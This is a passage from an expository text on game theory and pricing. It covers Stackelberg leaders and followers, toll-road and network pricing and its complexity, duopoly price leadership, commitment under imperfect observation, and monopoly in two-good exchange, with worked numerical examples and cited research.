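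Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) show in *Pure or Unstable* that this pattern is typical of games with one leader, one follower and a finite list of options for each. They call an optimistic equilibrium unstable if the follower has another best response that would leave the leader worse off. If the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment, which is either a definite action that is stable or a lottery that is unstable.

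The proof is geometric. As long as the follower's response stays the same, the leader's expected payoff is linear in its chosen probabilities, so its best lottery lies at a corner of the region where that response is best for the follower. A corner that is not a definite action also borders a region where another response is best, so the follower is indifferent between the two responses at that corner. Because the leader's payoffs are random, the leader is almost never indifferent between them. Its potential loss is also rarely tiny. If its payoffs are drawn uniformly between $-W$ and $W$, the chance that the best commitment is a lottery with a potential loss of $\Delta$ or less is at most a constant times $\Delta/W$.

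The theorem concerns ties, not errors in the leader's knowledge of the follower's payoffs. But the two are closely related, because even a tiny change in payoffs can make an indifferent follower strictly prefer the harmful response. If Cleo's true value were 4.29, she would turn down the lottery with an average toll of 4.3.

Bulinski and colleagues contrast their theorem with an earlier, more reassuring one by von Stengel and Zamir, which shows that in almost all finite games a leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic payoff by adjusting its lottery, even if the follower breaks ties against it. The company could charge 5 with probability 0.29, which gives Cleo a gain of 0.01 and the company 12.87. This protects the company if Cleo would break a tie against it, but not if it has misjudged Cleo's value by 0.02. Bulinski and colleagues therefore recommend a more cautious lottery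 whenever the leader cannot be sure how the follower will resolve near-ties. A definite action is safer, since for almost all payoffs the follower has only one best response to it.

### Pricing a whole network

Finding the best toll becomes much harder when the company owns several roads, because the best toll on one can depend on the tolls on the others. Suppose it owns two stretches of motorway, one after the other. Dev uses only the northern stretch and Eve only the southern, and each would pay up to 4. Finn needs both and would pay up to 6 in total. If the company charges 4 on each stretch, Finn takes the free road and revenue is 8. If it lowers one toll to 3, Finn still takes the free road and revenue falls to 7. If it charges 3 on each, all three drivers pay and revenue is 12.

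Once the company has decided which route each traveller should take, finding the best tolls is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Choosing the routes is harder because there are so many possible combinations. With 30 travellers and two routes each, there are about a billion.

In *A Bilevel Model of Taxation and Its Application to Optimal Highway Pricing* (1998), Labbé, Marcotte and Savard introduced a problem in which the leader sets tolls on some roads of a network to maximize its revenue, and travellers take the route with the lowest total of tolls and other travel costs. Roth and colleagues instead study tolls for a city that wants to reduce total travel time. Labbé and her co-authors proved that the general problem is NP-complete, although some special cases are easy. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if one can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. The NP-complete problems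 are the hardest of these, and researchers generally don't expect to find a method that is fast in every case.

Roch, Marcotte and Savard (2005), in *An approximation algorithm for Stackelberg network pricing*, proved that finding the tolls that maximize revenue stays hard even if all the numbers in the problem are small. They also found a fast method that always earns at least the maximum revenue divided by $\frac12\log_2 m + 1$, where $m$ is the number of toll roads. With 16 toll roads, that guarantees a third of the maximum. Joret (2008), in *Stackelberg Network Pricing is Hard to Approximate*, proved that, for some fixed percentage, getting within that percentage of the maximum revenue is also NP-hard.

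Briest, Hoefer and Krysta, in *Stackelberg Network Pricing Games* (2008), analysed a very simple policy, which is to charge the same price for everything. For $k$ followers and $m$ priced roads, the best revenue is at most about $\log k + \log m$ times what the single price earns. The one-road case shows where a logarithm can come from. Rank $n$ travellers by value, from $v_1$ down to $v_n$, and let $R^*$ be the revenue from the best toll. A toll of $v_j$ attracts at least $j$ travellers, so $j v_j \le R^*$, or $v_j \le R^*/j$. Adding these up gives

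$$v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n \le R^*\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n\right)$$

The sum in brackets grows like the logarithm of $n$. For a thousand travellers it is about 7.5, so a single toll can always collect at least 13% of the total the travellers would be willing to pay.

### When the follower's own problem is hard

A traveller can find the cheapest route with any navigation app, but other followers face problems that are computationally hard. For example, a shopper may have a bag that holds a limited weight and fill it with goods from the leader and its competitors. Choosing the best load is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

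*The Complexity of Stackelberg Pricing Games* (Grüne, Henke and colleagues, November 2025) proves that the leader's problem is then harder still, under standard assumptions. Pricing is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written $\Sigma_2^p$, for more than 50 follower problems, including the knapsack problem and the travelling salesman problem, in which the follower looks for the cheapest round trip through a list of places. Earlier researchers had conjectured completeness for knapsack pricing but had proved it only for restricted or artificial versions.

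The polynomial hierarchy ranks problems by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in the question. An NP question has the form "Is there a solution that passes this quick test?" A question at the second level has the form "Is there a choice such that, for every reply, the result passes this quick test?" If the followers are travellers, a list of tolls and routes can prove that a leader can earn at least 100, because anyone can check with a route finder that no traveller has a cheaper route. If the follower is the shopper, such a list is not enough, because one must also check that no other load would suit the shopper better, and there may be an enormous number of loads.

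"Complete" means that every question at the second level can be translated into a pricing problem of this kind. Grüne and colleagues start with a logical formula in two groups of true-or-false variables, $A$ and $B$, and ask whether some setting of $A$ makes the formula true for every setting of $B$. For each variable in $A$, the leader sells two products, one standing for "true" and one for "false". The follower buys the cheaper one, so the leader's prices determine a setting of $A$. If both are too expensive, the follower buys a competitor's product. The leader also sells one more product, which the follower can avoid buying only by finding a setting of $B$ that makes the formula false. The leader can therefore reach a certain revenue exactly when the answer to the logical question is yes. A general translation technique extends the result to the other follower problems. The proof uses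 optimistic ties, and the result still holds if the leader is not allowed to set negative prices.

Planners often write an NP-hard problem as an integer program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and give it to a standard solver. Computing the best prices is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, and no integer program of reasonable size can express every case of such a problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most computer scientists think unlikely. Even a machine that answered every NP question instantly would not make pricing easy. An algorithm can still alternate between proposing prices and computing the follower's response, but it may need an enormous number of rounds.

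These are all worst-case results. Under the same assumptions, they rule out a method that is fast on every example, but particular examples can still be easy. Ana, Ben and Cleo's road can be solved by hand in a few seconds. The 2025 theorem does not cover toll roads in general, because it requires the follower's problem to be NP-hard, and finding the cheapest route is not. Scheder and Tantow list easier cases for followers whose own problem is easy. If the leader prices only a few items, the computing time stays manageable even in a large market. There is also a fast method if the leader must set prices so that the follower buys everything it offers, so the difficulty lies in deciding which items not to sell.

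### The same road without a leader

Ana, Ben and Cleo's road has room for everyone and an extra trip costs nothing, so at any toll there is more room than the travellers want. The market-clearing price is therefore 0, as it is for the surplus water from the spring, and all three travellers use the road.

All the travellers also use the toll road at the leader's toll of 4. The total surplus is 18 in both cases, and the toll only moves 12 of it from the travellers to the company. Unlike the square-root buyer, each traveller makes one trip or none, and the company's best toll is low enough that they all still use the road.

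That outcome depends on the travellers' values. If they are 9, 3 and 2, then tolls of 9, 3 and 2 earn 9, 6 and 6 respectively, so the company charges 9 and serves only Ana.

| | Values 9, 5, 4 | Values 9, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Market-clearing toll | 0 | 0 |
| Total surplus when the market clears | 18 | 14 |
| Leader's toll | 4 | 9 |
| Leader's revenue | 12 | 9 |
| Travellers' surplus under the leader | 6 | 0 |
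| Total surplus under the leader | 18 | 9 |

Ben and Cleo take the slow road although the fast one has room for them, so a surplus of 5 is lost. The company would let Ben in for 3, but with a single toll it would have to charge Ana the same and lose 6 on her trip. If it could charge each traveller a different toll, it would collect up to 14 and turn nobody away. A single toll could also capture the whole surplus, with nobody turned away, if all the travellers placed the same value on the fast road. *Negative Prices in Network Pricing Games* (2019) cites a related result by Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, who found that a profit-seeking owner of a set of parallel roads can set efficient tolls when travellers have a fixed value for the trip.

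The same market can have several Stackelberg equilibria that lose different amounts of surplus. If the values are 12, 6 and 4, the company earns 12 whether it sets the toll at 12, 6 or 4. A toll of 4 serves everybody and loses no surplus, a toll of 6 loses 4, and a toll of 12 loses 10 out of a possible 22. All three tolls are Stackelberg equilibria under the optimistic rule, and the company has no reason to prefer one over another.

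## Two firms setting prices one after the other

A rival seller responds to the leader's price by setting its own price, unlike travellers, who respond to a toll by choosing a road. One can therefore check whether each firm's price is a best response to the other's, which makes it easier to see in what sense a Stackelberg equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

Two firms sell similar but not identical goods that cost nothing to make. At prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, firm 1 sells $12 - 2p_1 + p_2$ units and firm 2 sells $12 - 2p_2 + p_1$. A firm that raises its price by 1 loses two units of sales, and its rival gains one. The example is a rescaled case of the model that *Endogenous price leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2004) uses to study which firm will lead.

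Suppose first that the firms set their prices at the same time. Firm 1's profit is $p_1(12 - 2p_1 + p_2)$, which is highest at $p_1 = 3 + p_2/4$. Firm 2's best response is $3 + p_1/4$. Each price is a best response to the other only when both are 4, and each firm then sells 8 units and earns 32.

Now let firm 1 commit to its price first. Firm 2 sees it and charges $3 + p_1/4$, so firm 1's reduced objective is

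$$F(p_1) = p_1\left(12 - 2p_1 + 3 + \frac{p_1}{4}\right) = 15p_1 - \frac{7}{4}p_1^2$$

This is concave, with its peak at $30/7$, or about 4.29. Firm 2 responds with $57/14$, about 4.07.

| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Firm 1 leads | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.14 | 33.15 |
| Firm 1 changes its price afterwards | 4.02 | 4.07 | 32.29 | 32.06 |

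The last row seems to violate the condition for a Nash equilibrium, that no firm can gain by deviating alone. With firm 2's price fixed at $57/14$, firm 1's best price is $3 + 57/56$, about 4.02, and cutting to it would raise firm 1's profit from 32.14 to 32.29.

### Prices and plans

Nash's definition concerns strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies an action for every situation in which a party may have to act. Buchholtzer and De Lara (2025), in *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling*, state the rule that a strategy can depend only on what the party observes, so a party that observes nothing can only have a constant strategy. When the firms choose at the same time, each firm's strategy is therefore a single price. When firm 1 leads, its strategy is still a single price, but firm 2 sees that price, so firm 2's strategy is to charge $3 + p_1/4$ for every possible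 $p_1$. The price of $57/14$ is only the value of this function at $p_1 = 30/7$.

A test for Nash equilibrium holds the other firm's strategy fixed, and firm 2's strategy is its whole pricing function, not a single price. If firm 1 cuts its price from $30/7$ to 4.02, firm 2 therefore charges 4.00 instead of 4.07, and firm 1 earns 32.02 instead of 32.14. No other price earns firm 1 more, because $30/7$ maximizes $F$. Firm 2's plan is also a best response to $30/7$, so the price and the plan are a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game.

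They are also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because firm 2's plan specifies its best price for every $p_1$, including prices that firm 1 never charges in equilibrium. Game theorists find such equilibria by backward induction, solving the last mover's problem first, as the substitution into $F$ does.

The pair of prices, 4.29 and 4.07, is not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The two-term slope formula for the leader shows why. At the leader's best price,

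$$\underbrace{12 - 4p_1 + p_2}_{-1.07} + \underbrace{p_1 \cdot \tfrac14}_{+1.07} = 0$$

The first term is what firm 1 gains from a higher price if firm 2's price stays fixed, and the second is what it gains from firm 2's response. In a simultaneous Nash equilibrium at positive prices, the first term must be zero. The two equilibria can therefore coincide only if the second term is also zero, either because the follower does not react to small changes in the leader's price or because its reaction does not affect the leader's payoff.

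According to the University of Pisa's *Algorithmic game theory* lectures, a leader earns at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game if it faces one follower with a single best response to each of the leader's actions. The leader can commit to its action from that equilibrium, and the follower's best response is then its own action from the same equilibrium. The follower has no such guarantee. For example, in a small game from the same lectures, the follower gets 2 in the simultaneous equilibrium and $\gamma$ when the other player leads, where $\gamma$ can be any positive number.

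### The seller's price and the buyer's vow

The distinction between actions and plans matters even more for a seller and a buyer. In the square-root market, the seller commits to a price of 2 and the buyer takes 1/16 of a unit. Suppose instead that the seller chose a price and the buyer chose a quantity at the same time, and that the buyer had to pay the seller's price. For any fixed positive quantity, the seller would earn more by raising the price, so no price is best. Since the buyer wants a positive quantity at every price, no combination of price and quantity is a Nash equilibrium.

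With a legal price limit of 10, there is an equilibrium in which the seller charges 10 and the buyer, expecting this, takes 0.0025 units. The seller earns 0.0225 and the buyer's surplus is 0.025. If the seller instead commits in advance to a price of 2, it earns 0.0625 and the buyer's surplus is 0.125, so both gain from the commitment. The seller has a reason to charge less than the limit only when the buyer follows a demand schedule rather than choosing a fixed quantity.

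Suppose the seller again moves first, but the buyer vows to buy nothing at any price above 1.2 and the usual $1/(4p^2)$ at any other price. The seller's profit rises until the price reaches 1.2 and is zero above it, so the seller charges 1.2 and earns 0.035, and the buyer never has to act on the vow. The buyer's surplus is 0.208, up from 0.125. This is a Nash equilibrium because the seller's price maximizes its profit given the buyer's plan, and the buyer gets exactly the quantity it wants at 1.2.

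If the seller charged 2 anyway, the buyer could either refuse and get nothing or buy 1/16 of a unit for a surplus of 0.125. It would buy, so a seller who knows the buyer's tastes will ignore the threat to refuse. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because the buyer's plan includes a refusal it would not want to carry out. Nash's condition alone rules out very little here, because any price of 1 or more, including the market-clearing price of 1, can be an equilibrium price if the buyer plans to refuse every other price.

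The duopoly has a similar equilibrium, in which firm 2 plans to charge 4 whatever firm 1 does. Firm 1's best price is then 4, so the simultaneous outcome is also a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game. It is not subgame perfect, because if firm 1 charged $30/7$, firm 2's best response would be 4.07. But sticking to 4 would cost firm 2 only about 0.01. Subgame perfection excludes any threat that would be costly to carry out, however small the cost, and it is a less convincing prediction when the cost is almost nothing. Firm 2 has little reason to make the threat here, because it earns 32 if firm 1 believes the threat and 33.15 if firm 1 charges $30/7$ and firm 2 charges 4.07.

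### A follower with a binding rule

A threat is no longer empty if the party making it cannot back down. Suppose firm 2 installs pricing software that it cannot override. The software charges 5.50 if firm 1 charges 7.50, and zero otherwise. Firm 1 earns 18.75 by charging 7.50. The most it can earn at any other price is 18, by charging 3. It therefore charges 7.50, and firm 2 earns 46.75.

That is more than firm 2 would get from a cartel, in which the two firms would maximize their joint profit by both charging 6 and would earn 36 each. Buyers also do worse under firm 2's rule than under the cartel. If these demands come from buyers who value the goods in money, their surplus at quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$ is $(q_1^2 + q_1q_2 + q_2^2)/3$, which is 33.25 under firm 2's rule and 36 under the cartel.

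*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* finds both effects in a richer model, where one firm's algorithm reacts quickly to a rival's price and keeps the same rule for many periods. The rival need not look ahead or agree to anything. In simulations, a rival that uses a simple rule to learn what prices to set soon reaches the same outcome.

In this example, firm 2 is the Stackelberg leader because it commits to a pricing rule before firm 1 chooses its price, even though firm 2 posts its own price second. To identify the leader, we therefore need to know which firm can still change its decision, as well as the order in which the prices are posted.

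### When the follower cannot see clearly

A commitment also has to be visible to the other firm. If firm 2 must choose without seeing firm 1's price, its strategy is just a single price, and the only Nash equilibrium has both firms charging 4, even though firm 1 chose first.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the same effect occurs when the follower observes the leader's move slightly imperfectly. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs in Bagwell's example. Each player chooses either S, their action in the Stackelberg outcome, or C, their action in the simultaneous-move outcome. The leader's payoff is listed first.

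| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

C gives the leader 1 more than S whatever the follower does, so with simultaneous choices both play C and get 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice first, its best response is to copy that choice, so the leader commits to S and gets 5.

Now suppose the follower sees a signal of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. The only equilibrium without randomizing is then the one in which both play C. The leader can't always play S in equilibrium, because the follower would expect S and play S after either signal, treating any signal of C as an error. The leader could then switch to C without changing the follower's move, and get 6. The same argument holds if the signal is wrong one time in a million.

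It also applies to the two firms. Say firm 2 reads firm 1's price with an error, and any reading is possible at any price. If firm 2 is sure that the price is $30/7$, it charges 4.07 whatever it reads. Firm 1 would then rather charge 4.02 than $30/7$. If firm 2 expected 4.02, it would charge slightly less than 4.07, and the prices would keep falling in this way to 4.

The reply came from van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, who objected to leaving out randomized strategies. Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium with randomizing that is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give the formulas for a game with the same equilibria. If the signal is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the leader plays S with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. The follower always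 plays S after a signal of S, and after a signal of C it plays S with probability

$$\frac{1 - 4\varepsilon}{2 - 4\varepsilon}$$

With 1% noise this is 0.49. The leader plays C 1% of the time, so a signal of C is equally likely to be true or false, and the follower is indifferent between its two responses. The follower plays C just often enough to cancel the leader's gain from switching. The leader's expected payoff is 4.99, almost the full 5. Turocy calculates that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the signal is right at least 75% of the time.

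There is a third equilibrium, in which the leader plays S only 1% of the time and gets 4.01. With noise, it is therefore unclear which equilibrium the players will reach. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the one near the Stackelberg outcome, and Huck and Müller's laboratory subjects moved towards that outcome as they gained experience. The weakness of this equilibrium, in which the leader plays S 99% of the time, is that the leader is indifferent between S and C, so its own payoff gives it no reason to play S with exactly that probability.

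Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the value of information shapes the value of commitment*, object to a different step. Bagwell's follower ignores the signal because it is already certain what the leader has done. A real follower usually has some doubt about the leader's preferences or rationality, so it has a reason to look at the signal.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also consider a follower who either sees the leader's choice perfectly or sees nothing, while the leader knows only the probability of each. With the payoffs above, the leader can commit to S without randomizing if the follower sees the choice at least half the time. In equilibrium, a follower who sees nothing assumes the leader chose S and plays S. If the leader switched to C, it would get 6 from that follower but only 4 from one who sees the choice, for an average no higher than the 5 it gets from S. With Hörtnagl and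 Kerschbamer's own payoffs, the threshold is three quarters. The leader can therefore still commit to S when there is a 40% chance that the follower sees nothing, but a 1% chance that the follower misreads the choice removes every equilibrium in which the leader does so without randomizing. The difference arises because a follower who sees the choice perfectly cannot dismiss a deviation as an error.

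Costly observation causes the same problem as inaccurate observation. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that even a small cost of observing the leader brings payoffs back to what they would be if the follower could see nothing, because a follower who is already sure what the leader has done won't pay to check. This holds both in standard quantity games and in price games with differentiated products. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies a contest where the second mover chooses how precise a signal to buy, and finds a randomized equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

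According to *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996), a particular subgame-perfect equilibrium may not survive small noise when there are several leaders and followers. But for almost all payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game is close to an equilibrium outcome of the noisy game.

How much these results matter in practice for a price-setting leader depends on how customers and rivals learn its price. A shopper sees the exact price on the tag and has to look at it anyway to buy. A rival firm knows the price much less accurately if the leader gives secret discounts or charges customers different prices.

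### Leading in prices and leading in quantities

Firm 1 gains only 0.14 from setting its price first, while firm 2 gains 1.15. In von Stackelberg's duopoly, where firms choose quantities, the follower loses instead. Salas derives the general result for a price of $p_0 - \alpha(q_1 + q_2)$ and a unit cost of $c$. If the firms choose simultaneously, each earns 1/9 of $(p_0 - c)^2/\alpha$. If one firm leads, it earns 1/8 of that amount and the follower earns 1/16. In the earlier numerical example, the leader therefore gains 2 and the follower loses 7.

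In both markets, the leader moves in the direction that prompts a response it benefits from. A quantity leader increases its output, which lowers the price the follower receives and leads the follower to cut back. By contrast, a price leader raises its price, which sends customers to the follower and leads the follower to raise its own price.

The price follower also earns more than the leader, for a reason that van Damme and Hurkens (2004) give for identical firms. Firm 2 could match the leader's price of 4.29, and both firms would then earn 33.06. Instead, it undercuts slightly, which raises its own profit to 33.15 and reduces the leader's to 32.14.

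von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proves that these two patterns are the only ones for a broad class of symmetric duopolies. The follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would with simultaneous choices, and never an amount in between. The theorem requires a single symmetric Nash equilibrium, and each player's payoff must move steadily in one direction with the rival's choice along the player's own best responses.

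Leadership also has opposite effects on efficiency in the two examples. If the firms were price-takers, prices would equal unit costs, which are 0 in the price duopoly and 2 in the quantity duopoly.

| | Market clears | Both firms choose at once | One firm leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price duopoly: total profit | 0 | 64 | 65.3 |
| Price duopoly: buyers' surplus | 144 | 64 | 61.2 |
| Price duopoly: total surplus | 144 | 128 | 126.5 |
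| Quantity duopoly: total profit | 0 | 32 | 27 |
| Quantity duopoly: buyers' surplus | 72 | 32 | 40.5 |
| Quantity duopoly: total surplus | 72 | 64 | 67.5 |

Having a leader moves a duopoly further from the market-clearing outcome when the firms set prices, but closer to it when they set quantities. Buyers therefore benefit from a leader only in the quantity duopoly.

### Which firm goes first

If both firms prefer to follow, it is unclear who will lead. Von Stackelberg saw this problem in 1934 and thought that such markets might have no stable outcome. Van Damme and Hurkens study the problem with a game in which each firm can set its price early or late, and a firm that waits sees any price the other has already set. Both firms waiting is not an equilibrium, because they would then choose at the same time and earn 32 each, and either could earn 32.14 by going early. The game has three equilibria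 without randomizing: both firms set a price of 4 early, firm 1 leads and firm 2 waits, or firm 2 leads and firm 1 waits.

To choose among them, van Damme and Hurkens use risk dominance, which selects the equilibrium that is safer to count on when neither player knows what the other expects. Both leadership equilibria are safer than the one in which both firms move early. If the firms' costs differ, the safest equilibrium has the low-cost firm leading. Suppose firm 1's unit cost rises to 1 while firm 2's stays at zero. Firm 1 then earns 0.94 more by following than by leading, and firm 2 earns 0.90 more. Because the high-cost firm gains more by waiting, it waits longer, and the low-cost firm takes the less profitable role of leader.

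Pastine and Pastine (2004) reach a less clear-cut answer by assuming that delaying a price announcement is costly to the firm. However small that cost, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium in which one firm leads and the other follows. Instead, the firms fight a war of attrition, each waiting in the hope that the other will announce first. One firm may lead more often, but it will not lead every price change.

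A firm with a large enough cost advantage prefers to lead rather than follow. Amir and Stepanova show this for general demand in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly*. If firm 1's unit cost is 8 and firm 2's is zero, firm 2 earns 51.57 as the leader and 51.44 as the follower. Firm 1 sells less than one unit in both cases, so firm 2 gains few extra sales by undercutting it.

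Online shops show something like a second-mover advantage. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe five large US online retailers, some of which update prices weekly, some daily and some within the hour. The faster firms react to the slower ones and charge substantially less. In the model in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, the faster firm also earns more, and prices lie between the simultaneous and the Stackelberg levels. In the duopoly above, the follower's price of 4.07 is lower than the leader's but higher than the 4 that both firms would charge without a leader, so a fast seller's lower price need not mean fierce competition.

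### More than two firms in line

A quantity leader's advantage shrinks as more firms move after it. In an example with three firms, the price is still 14 minus total output, the unit cost is still 2, and each firm sees the outputs of all the firms before it. Buyers would take 12 units if the price equaled the unit cost. The last firm makes half of what the other two leave of those 12 units. The second firm foresees this, and its best output is half of what the first firm leaves. The first firm's best output is 6 however many firms follow, so the three firms make 6, 3 and 1.5 units.

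| Number of firms | Total output if they choose at once | Total output if they choose in turn | First firm's profit if they choose at once | First firm's profit if they choose in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 16 | 18 |
| 3 | 9 | 10.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 11.25 | 5.76 | 4.5 |

With three firms, the first gains nothing by moving first, and with four it would do better if all chose at once. The guarantee for a leader with one follower fails here because later firms also lead those that choose after them. If the first of four firms made only 2.4 units, its output when all four choose at once, the second would make 4.8 rather than 2.4 because it knows the third and fourth will then produce less.

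Total output approaches the market-clearing 12 units as more firms choose one after another. *Equilibrium in the Canonical Stackelberg Triopoly via Response Functions and Fixed-Point Theory* (Badev, Pavlov and Zlatanov, 2026) traces this result to 1986 work by Boyer and Moreaux on firms with linear costs. With $n$ firms, output falls short of 12 units by $12/2^n$ if they choose in turn and by $12/(n+1)$ if they choose at the same time. Ten firms therefore make 11.99 units in the first case and 10.91 in the second.

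## An exchange of two goods in which one trader names the price

The leaders in the earlier markets sold for money, and the models left out what they later bought with it. *An Introduction to Imperfect Competition via Bilateral Oligopoly* (2018) recounts Shubik's case for studying market power in a closed model instead, where traders exchange goods whose total amounts are fixed. The smallest closed model has two traders and two goods. Trader A owns one unit of good 1, and trader B owns one unit of good 2. Both have the utility $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$, so each starts with a utility of 1 and would like some of the other's good. Let the price $p$ be the number of units of good 2 that B gives A for each unit of good 1.

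### Both equilibria

At a price of $p$, B can afford any bundle with $px_1 + x_2 = 1$. The amount of good 2 that a trader would give up for a little more of good 1, per unit, is the trader's marginal rate of substitution. For this utility it is $\sqrt{x_2/x_1}$. B buys good 1 until the rate has fallen to the price, which means $x_2 = p^2x_1$. Putting this into the budget gives B's best response:

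$$x_1 = \frac{1}{p(1+p)}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

If A names the price, A keeps whatever B does not buy and receives $1/(1+p)$ units of good 2 in payment. A's reduced objective is therefore

$$F(p) = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{p(1+p)}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{1+p}}$$

This function is not concave, because it flattens out towards 1 at high prices. As in the square-root market, it helps to write A's utility in terms of the quantity $q$ that A sells. A receives $\frac12(\sqrt{q^2+4q} - q)$ units of good 2 in return, which is a concave function of $q$. A's utility is therefore also concave in $q$, so $F$ has a single peak, at a price of about 1.745.

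To find the market-clearing price, let A take the price as given too. A's unit of good 1 is worth $p$ units of good 2, and the same calculation as for B shows that A would keep $1/(1+p)$ of it and sell $p/(1+p)$. Excess demand for good 1 is

$$\frac{1}{p(1+p)} - \frac{p}{1+p} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

which is zero only at a price of 1. The market for good 2 then clears as well, by Walras' law. Each trader ends up with half a unit of each good.

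| Price of good 1 | B buys | A would sell as a price-taker | A's utility if A names this price | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.694 | 0.444 | 1.298 | 1.500 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 1.5 | 0.267 | 0.600 | 1.489 | 1.291 |
| 1.745 | 0.209 | 0.636 | 1.493 | 1.254 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.750 | 1.457 | 1.155 |

Leading cannot leave A worse off than market clearing, because A could always name the market-clearing price and get a utility of 1.414. By symmetry, if B led, it would name a price of 1/1.745 (about 0.573), and the traders' utilities would be swapped. Both traders therefore want to lead, whereas each firm in the price duopoly preferred to follow.

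### Balanced quantities and a market that does not clear

At a price of 1.745, B buys 0.209 units of good 1 and A delivers them, so supply equals demand in the everyday sense. But Arrow and Debreu define excess demand using the quantities people would choose if they took the price as given. A price-taking A would want to sell 0.636 units at 1.745, so good 1 is in excess supply by 0.427 units. Condition 4 rules out excess supply at a positive price. A could not carry out this price-taking plan anyway, because it would bring in 1.109 units of good 2 and only one unit exists.

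In the trade that actually takes place, the goods balance and B has the best bundle it can afford, but A does not. At the price of 1.745, A could use its endowment to buy a bundle with a utility of 1.657, while the bundle it gets has a utility of 1.493. Condition 2 therefore fails only for A.

Shops are often in A's position. A shopkeeper with a large markup would gladly serve another customer at the posted price, but does not lower the price to attract one because the regular customers would then pay less too.

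The term "market clearing" can obscure this difference because it is defined in more than one way. *On the foundation of monopoly in bilateral exchange* (Busetto, Codognato and colleagues, 2023) uses it for any price at which the other traders' demand equals the amount a monopolist has decided to offer. By that definition, 1.745 clears the market. Arrow and Debreu also require the amount offered to be what a price-taker would offer.

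### The trades that A and B leave undone

After trading at 1.745, A has 0.791 units of good 1 and 0.364 of good 2. A's marginal rate of substitution is 0.68, while B's is 1.745. A would trade away a little more of good 1 for anything above 0.68 units of good 2 per unit, and B would give almost 1.745, so both can still gain. If A gives B another 0.1 units of good 1 for 0.11 units of good 2, A's utility rises from 1.493 to 1.520 and B's from 1.254 to 1.281.

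A does not reach this outcome by naming a lower price, because the lower price would apply to everything it sells. A decides how much to sell by looking at marginal revenue, the extra good 2 it receives per extra unit of good 1 sold after allowing for the price cut. It sells until marginal revenue falls to its rate of substitution, 0.68, whereas a price-taker would sell until its rate of substitution equalled the price. Busetto and colleagues prove the monopolist's condition for a large class of economies, as long as the monopolist keeps some of its own good and demand is smooth and takes each value at only one price. A could later offer the extra 0.1 units at a lower price, but if B expected that, B would buy less at 1.745.

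Brown and Lee suggest measuring the waste with a method due to Debreu, which finds the smallest fraction of the economy's resources that could give everyone the same utility as now. *Antitrust in the Edgeworth Box* (Busetto, Codognato and colleagues, 2023) discusses their work. Adding up utilities wouldn't work, because each person's utility only ranks outcomes for that person. Here the efficient way to give A a utility of 1.493 is with 0.557 units of each good, and B needs 0.393. The total is 0.951 units of each good, so A's price wastes the equivalent of about 5% of both.

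According to the HET Website, Edgeworth showed in 1897 that two monopolists who agree on a price but not on quantities end up off the contract curve, the set of efficient divisions of the goods.

The inefficiency arises because A names a price per unit. If A could instead make a take-it-or-leave-it offer that set both quantities, B would accept any trade that left it with a utility of at least 1, its utility without trade. A's best offer would be a quarter of a unit of good 1 for three quarters of a unit of good 2.

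| | Market clears | A names the price | A names the whole trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 sold | 0.5 | 0.209 | 0.25 |
| Good 2 paid | 0.5 | 0.364 | 0.75 |
| Good 2 per unit of good 1 | 1 | 1.745 | 3 |
| A's utility | 1.414 | 1.493 | 1.732 |
| B's utility | 1.414 | 1.254 | 1 |
| Resources needed for the same utilities | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The third outcome is efficient, but B gains nothing from it. B is better off under the inefficient price because it can choose its own quantity. Busetto, Codognato and colleagues (2025), in *Monopoly in Bilateral Exchange*, call a general version of this the Shitovitz paradox. For every monopoly outcome in their model, there is an outcome in the core that the monopolist prefers and that leaves no small trader better off. The core is the set of outcomes that no group of traders could improve on by trading only among themselves. In their example, the monopolist's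 utility rises from 0.875 to 1.095, and the small traders' falls from 1.25 to 1, which is what they would have had without trade.

### One large trader and a crowd of small ones

A single buyer might plausibly take A's price as given when A can commit to that price. Busetto and colleagues instead model a monopolist who owns all of good 1 and many small traders who own good 2, each too small to affect the price. The monopolist offers a quantity, and the price adjusts until the small traders want to buy exactly that much. If the small traders all have B's tastes and together own one unit of good 2, the monopolist offers 0.209 units and the price settles at 1.745.

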